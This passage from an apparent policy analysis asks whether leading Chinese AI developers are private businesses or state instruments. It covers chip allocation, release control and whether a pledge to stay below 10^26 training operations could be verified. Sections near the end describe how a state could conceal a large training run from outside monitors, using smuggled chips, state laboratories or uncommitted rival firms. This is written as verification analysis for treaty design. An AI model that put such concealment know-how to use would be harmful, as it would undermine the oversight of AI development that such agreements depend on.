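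Defenders of this view can also point out that Washington gives orders to AI companies. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Few people concluded that Anthropic was a state program. The parallel is imperfect, because an American company can sue its government with some hope of winning, while a Chinese developer has no comparable protection at home.

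### Neither private nor state-owned

The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in "Beyond Ownership" (2015) that the distinction between private and state-owned firms explains little about China. Large companies of both kinds enjoyed privileged access to markets, received subsidies, stayed close to officials and carried out government policy. Ownership could also be a misleading guide to state control, since officials sometimes had trouble controlling state-owned companies and could have considerable influence over private ones.

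The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai call the system that has developed since then "party-state capitalism". In their account, China's older state capitalism aimed mainly at economic growth, whereas the party now puts its political security first and expects private firms to serve it. Its tools include party organisations inside companies and small state shareholdings. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai add that foreign governments respond by treating Chinese firms in general as security threats, including those with little connection to the state.

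Cheng and Lim apply a similar approach to AI by separating the state's roles as investor, regulator and buyer. As an investor, the state usually holds minority stakes, and as a regulator, it often relies on local incentives. Cheng and Lim find that contracts and regulations tightly restrict how companies that sell surveillance systems to the government can use its data. This limits the advantage of having the state as a customer, and companies often rely on synthetic, public or proprietary data instead. They also find that companies also influence the state by helping to shape the rules that officials enforce.

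WireScreen reaches the same conclusion from the share registers and calls "private or state-owned?" the wrong question. It suggests asking who holds the economic interest, who holds the votes, which legal entity the stake is in, and who stands behind the registered shareholder. These questions are sensible for an investor but less useful to someone worried about a hidden training run, which would not appear in a share register.

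The mixed view is the most accurate description of how these companies usually deal with the state, but it is also the hardest to disprove. It is consistent with a developer obeying an official, bargaining, or quietly ignoring advice. A government deciding whether to trust a promise needs a more definite prediction.

### Observations that would separate the positions

A developer that openly refused a serious official request and suffered no penalty would be strong evidence that it was a private business. Nobody outside China has documented such a case among these companies. The closest is DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia chips after its training on Huawei hardware failed, but officials had apparently encouraged rather than ordered the company to use Huawei hardware. A refusal would probably happen in private, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that companies always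 obey.

State-assigned research goals would support the instrument view. The one mild example is from 2017, when the science ministry recruited Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to a "national team" for AI and gave each a field. Alibaba already had a business in its field, smart cities, so the ministry was at least partly endorsing the company's existing work. No public document assigns DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu a goal for its main models.

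Pooled chips would be even stronger evidence of a state program, because companies that compete for customers would be unlikely to give up their scarcest resource voluntarily. Outsiders have instead seen rationing. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some of Nvidia's H200s if they stated how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, reports that the total under discussion was below 200,000, less than half of what companies had requested. 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, adds that the companies could use the H200s only for training and had to serve their users with Chinese chips.

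These accounts all rely on one story in The Information, but later deliveries are consistent with it. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Officials kept the power to decide how many chips each company received and for what purpose, but they divided the chips between two rivals. If they had wanted a single national project, they would have sent all the chips to the same place.

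The last possible sign is a secret model that a developer keeps for the state and that is much stronger than anything it has released. According to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek publishes the same models it runs for its own users and would not release an inferior version. He also said that DeepSeek would publish its strongest model. Those statements don't rule out models that it neither publishes nor sells. Every large developer has unreleased models, and MiniMax has registered some with the authorities. No public evidence shows that any of the companies keeps one for the government, though there would be none if the secret were well kept.

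The observations therefore favour the view that the companies normally act as private businesses. They hardly test the view that the companies are instruments of the state, because that view is mainly about what they would do if Beijing insisted.

### Five questions in place of one label

A government considering an agreement can ask narrower questions. The confidence levels in the table show how well the public evidence supports each answer.

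| Question | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides releases? | Liang, unless officials object (high) | Management, unless officials object (high) | The founders, unless officials object (medium) | Management, unless officials object (high) |
| Who allocates scarce chips? | Huawei and Chinese officials, for much of the supply (medium) | Alibaba for its own chips, officials for H200s (medium) | Cloud companies and other suppliers (low) | Cloud companies and other suppliers (medium) |
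| Who can order a halt? | Liang or the party-state (high) | Management or the party-state (high) | Yang Zhilin or the party-state (high) | Management or the party-state (high) |
| Who would know of a secret project? | Liang and a small team, perhaps officials (low) | Senior managers and some cloud staff, perhaps officials (low) | The team and probably its cloud suppliers (low) | The team and probably its cloud suppliers (medium) |
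| Whose promise binds? | Liang's binds the company but not officials (medium) | The board's binds the company but not officials (medium) | Yang's probably binds the company but not officials (low) | The board's binds the company but not officials (medium) |

Control over model releases could soon change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasons that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider their release an unacceptable risk. Xi Jinping endorsed openness in a July speech but also called for "security and controllability", and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a system in which basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing and more advanced ones a security review. Developers would be barred from publishing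 the most sensitive models or allowed to offer them only within China. Officials would then effectively decide whether the models that matter most to a rival are released.

Chips give officials more routine influence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies must keep outside the mainland most of the H200s they may buy under American licences. Alibaba is the least exposed to such decisions because it designs chips and owns a cloud business. Moonshot discloses too little for a confident answer.

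Officials could stop any training run they knew about, and this is almost equally true of all four companies. But they may not know about every run, since Beijing seems to have been surprised by how DeepSeek and Moonshot handled users' data. Companies must explain each H200 purchase, which tells officials a little about planned training runs, but a company can state one purpose and later pursue another.

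A promise from only the company or only the state would not be enough. Liang controls nearly all of DeepSeek's votes, so no investor could make him break a pledge, but an official could. ChinaTalk's analysts write that whether DeepSeek can pursue its ambitions "might not be up to them", and whether it can hold back might not be either. If Beijing made the promise, a company could break it without telling Beijing.

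### A pledge to stay below 10^26 operations

Suppose a Chinese developer promises not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law and in China's draft export catalogue. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would need 49 days for a run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly the size of Kimi K3's. A run that just broke the pledge would take a little over four times as long:

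10^26 ÷ (2.4 × 10^25) × 49 days = about 204 days

Cunningham's range for the smaller run is 33 to 146 days, depending on how efficiently the chips work and how often they fail. The range for the larger run is therefore about 140 to 610 days. Finishing in 90 days would take about 113,000 chips.

A 204-day run on 50,000 chips would give outsiders a fair amount of time to notice something, and earlier experiments would keep the cluster busy for much longer. The cluster would draw roughly 72 megawatts, based on Cunningham's figure for a smaller group of Ascend chips. The run would cost about $245 million if each chip rented for $1 an hour, which is a guess based on the chip's speed.

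The table shows what each channel might reveal if the company broke its promise without the state's help, and how that would change if the state hid the run.

| Channel | The company cheats alone | The state hides the run |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | A larger computing bill at Zhipu, months later; probably nothing at Alibaba | Officials can classify the contract |
| Share registers | Nothing | Nothing |
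| Model and export registration | Nothing until the company offers or exports the model | Nothing |
| Military procurement notices | Nothing | Nothing, if officials classify the purchase |
| Chip sales | A large order might reach the press | Huawei could keep the order secret |
| Satellite images and power use | A large data centre, but not what it does | The same |
| Staff, visitors and job advertisements | Hints, perhaps including a leak | Fewer hints, though a sudden silence could be one |
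| Published weights | Good evidence of a breach, after the training | Nothing, because nobody publishes them |

How easily outsiders could spot an extra $245 million in a company's accounts depends on the company. Zhipu spent about $160 million on computing for research in the first half of 2025, so the extra money would be easy to notice. For Alibaba, $245 million is about half a per cent of its three-year infrastructure plan. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish accounts, at least until they list.

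A national chip count would not help, because the 50,000 Ascend chips would be only a small share of it. Each has about half the raw speed of an H100, so together they equal about 25,000 H100s, or 1.4 per cent of ChinaTalk's central estimate for the chips inside China.

Published weights would be more useful, even if the developer did not disclose its data. A model trained on 35 trillion tokens would need about 476 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations, more than four times as many as K3 activates. Liang told investors that the largest American model activated about 800 billion parameters, while Chinese models were still in the tens of billions. A Chinese model big enough to break the pledge would probably stand out for its size when released. The developer could avoid this by training a smaller model on far more data, or by not releasing the model.

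If DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu broke the pledge alone, outsiders would probably find out eventually, though perhaps only after the training had finished. Beijing could find out sooner if it wanted to, because state-owned companies supply the electricity and officials can question the staff. Alibaba would be harder to catch, because it already runs many thousands of chips for other purposes and could call the training cluster a cloud expansion.

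A developer could also honour the pledge and still make a great deal of progress. Western commentators describe K3 as a frontier model, although it used only about a quarter of the computing the pledge permits. Cunningham notes that Epoch AI has no fixed threshold and counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten that had used the most computing when it came out. The pledge would also need careful wording to prevent a developer from stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations, renaming the model and continuing to train it.

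### If the state wanted to hide it

A government that wanted to conceal the run could use Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could in theory complete a K3-sized run in about five days. At that rate, 10,000 could reach 10^26 operations in about 104 days. Officials would need to obtain restricted hardware, but it would fit in a much smaller building, and smugglers have already brought GB300s into China.

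The government also would not have to use the company that made the promise. It could borrow the company's engineers and train the model at a state laboratory, or give the job to a rival developer that had promised nothing. The original company might then truthfully say it was complying, and an inspector with full access to its chips would find nothing wrong.

A large secret training run would still strain the supply of chips. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers use different software and connections, so officials could not easily combine spare chips from many companies into one training cluster. They would need a large block of identical chips when most developers already have fewer than they want. The first public sign might be delayed deliveries to DeepSeek or slower service for its users, but outsiders could not tell whether the cause was a secret run or a factory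 problem at Huawei.

If the state were determined to hide a training run, outsiders would probably not detect it through the public channels. Foreign governments would then depend on their intelligence services, which might find a suspicious data centre but not learn how many operations it had performed on one model.

### The cost of each mistake

A government that treats a private company as a state program will overestimate how well Chinese AI is coordinated. If American officials count the chips of five rival companies as if they belonged to one project, they will overestimate the competitor they face and may speed up their own AI development in response. They may also stop talking to the companies, whose engineers know more about the models than diplomats do.

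Mistaking private companies for state programs can partly turn them into state programs. As foreign investors withdrew from Chinese venture capital, state money filled much of the gap. A developer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad depends more on Huawei and on whoever allocates its chips. Bans on trading a company's shares would end some of the disclosures that outsiders now rely on. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai's account suggests a cycle in which Chinese firms move closer to the party, foreign governments restrict them, and the restrictions leave them with fewer alternatives to relying on the party.

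Officials who concentrate on state control can also overlook risks unrelated to it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attack didn't require Beijing's involvement, and the same weights would have been just as dangerous if an entirely private developer had released them.

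The opposite mistake is to treat a state program as a company. A government that makes it will trust audited accounts, shareholder rules and voluntary pledges, all of which officials in Beijing can override. It may not learn the truth until years later, as happened with Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program that passed for a drug maker. The House chairmen argue that removing Chinese AI could be harder than removing Huawei's equipment, because customers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products until people forget where it came from.

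Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. A hotel company choosing a model to answer customers' questions loses money if it rejects a cheap, harmless one, and it can test the model it chooses and replace it later. In an agreement to slow down AI, the other side could lose its lead by trusting a company that secretly works for the state, and might not find out in time to catch up. Wrongly suspecting the company could also destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. Either mistake would matter less if the slowdown relied on both governments inspecting chips, because using a chip for a forbidden training run breaks the agreement whoever owns the chip.
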